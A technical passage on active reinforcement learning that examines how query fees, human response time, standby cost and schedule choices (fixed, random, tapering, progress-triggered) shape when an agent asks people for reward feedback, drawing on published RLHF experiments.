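Under the Fixed-N rule of Tucker and colleagues, the number of queries is proportional to $c^{-2/3}$, where $c$ is the fee per query. Doubling the fee therefore cuts the number of queries by about 37%, for example from about 3,200 to about 2,000 with two arms and 10,000 pulls. To double the number of queries, the designer has to divide the fee by about 2.8.

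Other rules respond differently to a higher fee. To compare two arms that differ by $\Delta$, Worth-it-Width needs a number of queries roughly proportional to $1/(\Delta + w)^2$, where $w$ grows with the cube root of the fee. Doubling the fee still cuts the queries by 37% if the arms are equal, but by only about 14% at 10,000 pulls if they differ by 0.5.

For an exact planner with a short horizon, raising the fee can have no effect on supervision or end it altogether. In the 2018 bandit with 15 pulls, a query at the start adds 1.75 in expected reward, and the best plan is one query at any fee from 0.5 to 1.75. Doubling the fee from 0.5 to 1 doesn't change the plan, but raising it from 1.7 to 1.8 means that nobody ever judges the agent's actions.

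The fee that the agent sees may also differ from what an answer really costs. Fees make up a third of the Fixed-N bound on total loss when the two match, so if the agent sees a fee that is $\rho$ times the real cost, the bound grows by a factor of

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\rho^{-2/3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\rho^{1/3}.$$

| Fee the agent sees | Queries, compared with the best number | Increase in the bound on total loss |
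|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the real cost | 4.6 times as many | 86% |
| Half the real cost | 1.6 times as many | 6% |
| Twice the real cost | 37% fewer | 5% |
| Ten times the real cost | 78% fewer | 51% |

A rough estimate of the cost is therefore good enough, and by this measure it is worse to set the fee ten times too low than ten times too high. But a fee that is too low is easier to notice, because the people who answer the queries have too much work and can complain. If the fee is too high, the agent stops early, the workload is light, and nobody sees the extra mistakes. The two errors may also harm different people. In the trial, a high fee saves doctors' time, but more patients get the wrong drug.

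### What a judgement costs

Some judgements cost very little. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers would take about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each.

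Counting queries can hide differences in how long people take to answer them. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares types of feedback by the minutes of a person's time, because people take longer to choose between two behaviours than to give a simple label. After 20 minutes of feedback, every method that used preferences did considerably better than the method that used labels. An agent that pays the same fee for both would favour whichever gave it more information per query, even if the answer took a person much longer.

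The fee may also leave out the cost of waiting. Krueger and colleagues point out that keeping a person "on-call", ready to answer without delay, is itself costly. The agent that reaches a fork by chance does so in one episode out of ten, and it queries once, for a fee of 0.5, when it first gets there. If standby costs 0.1 per episode, waiting for that first visit costs about 1 on average, twice the fee. In a simple bandit the agent queries on consecutive pulls, so each query needs only one pull of standby, and the designer can add that cost to the fee.

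An agent that acts much faster than a person can answer can't get immediate judgements. One remedy is to ask in batches. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write that existing methods require an answer in every round, which is impractical. Their algorithm collects a batch of comparisons, chooses the most informative ones and lets several people answer at the same time. The agent can't use one answer in a batch to decide whether it needs the next, so it may request some that it would otherwise have skipped.

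### Four ways to decide when people are asked

The agent can choose when to ask for a reward, as in the rest of this theory, or the designer can decide by setting the times in advance, checking at random or waiting for a warning sign.

| Timing of queries | What it assumes | When people must be available |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses | The agent has a sound prior, the right fee and a correct view of whether rewards change | Until the agent stops asking |
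| A fixed early block | Rewards won't change, and the designer can judge how many answers are enough | On known dates at the start |
| Random checks throughout | Something may change, at a time nobody can predict | On dates the designer can draw in advance |
| A warning sign | Failures leave a trace that someone can see without paying | Whenever the sign might appear |

A fixed early block of requests gives people a predictable workload. *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts* (2026) models a similar process, in which an experimenter tests treatments for a set number of periods and then has to use a single treatment for the rest. The length of the test stays the same however clear or unclear the results are. Tucker and colleagues conjecture that such rules miss a lot in health care and self-driving cars, where it helps to ask in the right situations.

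**Random checks** work poorly for choosing between arms whose rewards never change. In the 2018 bandit with 100 pulls, a single query gains 11.9 on average after the fee if made at the first pull, but only 5.7 if made at a randomly chosen pull, because on average only half the pulls remain to benefit from it. Supervisors who doubt the agent's prior should therefore make their extra checks early too.

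Later checks are worthwhile if the rewards may drift, as in the earlier example, or if the agent may reach new states. If someone checks 1% of pulls over a run of 10,000, the first check after a change in the chosen arm comes about 100 pulls later on average, and the checks cost about 100 fees in total. The checks can't reveal that an arm the agent dropped has improved unless someone makes the agent pull it.

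The number of random checks should also depend on the fee. Krueger and colleagues tested a baseline that queried with probability $1/t$, so it asked as often at a fee of 50 as at a fee of 2. They give this as the reason it sometimes did poorly.

A warning sign can save most of these fees, but free signs are often weak evidence. Suppose a drug cures 60% of patients and 5% of the uncured phone to complain, so doctors expect two complaints per 100 patients. If the cure rate falls to 30%, the expected number rises only to 3.5, and an unchanged drug would produce four or more complaints about 14% of the time. Ten paid evaluations give stronger evidence. The expected number of cures falls from six to three, and an unchanged drug would produce three or fewer only about 5% of the time.

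The timing of queries also affects how long someone has to be available. In the drifting example, querying every 20 pulls gained 9.8 over 100 pulls. If standby costs 0.2 per pull and someone stays on call from pull 1 to pull 81, the standby cost is 16.2, which is more than the gain. But the query times are known in advance, so a person can come in for only those five pulls, at a cost of 1. A system that waits for a warning can't schedule people this way.

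People can also volunteer feedback when they see a problem. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment with robots that compares how informative volunteered and requested ratings are and how much effort they take. Volunteered feedback doesn't depend on the agent's judgement about when to ask, but people have to watch the agent to give it.

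### Early labels or labels throughout?

Christiano and colleagues compared giving feedback only at the start with giving it throughout training. Their system fits a neural network, the reward predictor, to people's choices between clips, then trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward. For this test, a program that knew the true reward answered in place of people. It gave 700 answers per robot task and about 5,500 per Atari game. The researchers averaged the results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games.

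Agents that got all their feedback at the start did poorly. In the game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers concluded that people should give feedback while the agent learns.

The true reward stayed the same in these experiments, but the agent's behaviour changed, so it reached situations that the early clips hadn't shown. An untrained Pong player probably scores very rarely, so clips of its play contain little evidence that scoring is good. These results support later queries in new states, as the theory for MDPs does, and don't contradict the bandit result.

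The objective also differed from that of active reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good policy at the end of training from few answers, and they didn't subtract a fee for each answer or count the reward the agent earned while learning. An agent that loses no reward by delaying its questions can wait until it has something useful to ask about.

In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a compromise. For the robots, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained agent, then asked at a rate proportional to

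$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{F + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

after $F$ frames of training. The rate halves after two million frames and falls to a tenth after 18 million, but never reaches zero. They wanted a good predictor from the start that could still adapt as the agent met new states. For the Atari games, they also trained the predictor on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones would have enough influence.

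The human contractors worked at uneven rates instead of keeping to the schedule, which may have concentrated their answers on a narrow range of situations. On most of the games, their answers were often about as useful as 40% fewer answers from the program. Human error and disagreements between contractors may also have contributed to this shortfall.

### Does a tapering schedule help?

Later experiments have found little benefit from tapering. *B-Pref* (2021) tested an existing method with queries at a constant, falling or rising rate, keeping the total number the same. The falling schedule started with twice as many queries per session as the constant one, and the rising schedule with half as many. Over ten runs per task, with a simulated teacher that always answered correctly, neither did much better than the constant rate in most environments. Queries continued as training went on under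 all three schedules, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if they stop early.

Even when people give feedback at a constant rate, early behaviour gets more labels. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) explains that this happens because early recordings are available for comparison longer. With 100 recordings, a pair completed by the 11th can be expected to get nine times as many labels as a pair completed by the 51st. The paper's method evens this out by asking for feedback more often later in training.

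Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, return to the schedule of asking often at first and then less. Their method, R4, learns from ratings such as "bad" or "good". They tested it on three simulated tasks with and without this schedule and a new way of choosing clips. In two of the three, R4 did about as well with neither. Either one alone was enough to maintain performance, and using both gave small but consistent improvements. Competing methods performed about the same or worse when given the schedule.

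Some experiments put all their queries in an early block without comparing that schedule with others. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered queries about a simulated robot opening a window, with a budget of 400 queries. The system asked 20 questions every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps and then stopped. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than one trained with an older method, but it also started with a hand-written estimate of the reward. That estimate acts like a prior and may be why so few answers were enough.

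### Asking when progress stalls

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested a warning-sign rule, SPARQ, on a simulated robot arm learning to pick up a cube. The agent asks for feedback when its progress gets worse by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It has a limited number of queries and must wait after each one. They compared it with agents that never asked, always asked or asked at random, all trained for 50,000 steps.

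| Rule | Successful grasps | Share of query budget used | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

Asking helped a great deal, but timing the questions by the warning sign worked no better than asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H think this is because the task was so simple that many moments were about equally good for asking. They argue that SPARQ's steadier rate of queries would tire people less, and they expect SPARQ to do better on harder tasks. They tested only one simulated task and leave testing across several random seeds to future work.

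At the table's fee of 0.05 per query, the agent that always asked had the highest return. The case for asking less therefore depends on a person's time costing more than the fee, which is the mismatch described above.

Unlike a Bayes-optimal agent, SPARQ has no prior over rewards and doesn't estimate what an answer is worth. Its queries also help the robot immediately, because the simulated expert chooses the robot's next action. A paid observation is useful only for later choices.

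Most importantly, the robot sees its ordinary reward without having to query for it, so it can tell when progress stalls. If an agent must query to see its reward, its estimates stay the same between queries, so under SPARQ's rule it would seem to have stopped improving. It would ask again after every waiting period until the budget ran out, and its queries would no longer warn that progress had stalled.

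Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also let the agent see its ordinary reward. After each episode, their agent asks several trainers about the actions it is least sure of and estimates each trainer's reliability from their answers. In tests with simulated trainers, the agent learned faster on most tasks. The tasks included three simple games and controlling blood glucose in simulated patients with diabetes. The method chooses which actions to ask about, but it includes no fee for asking and no rule for when to stop. It also asks about past actions, which the agents in Krueger and colleagues' model can't do.

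SPARQ sometimes kept asking after the robot had mastered the task. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest that a deployed system should stop once its success rate has stayed above a threshold for some time. Their robot could notice a later drop in its success rate and start asking again, but an agent that sees its reward only when it asks would need someone else to notice the drop.
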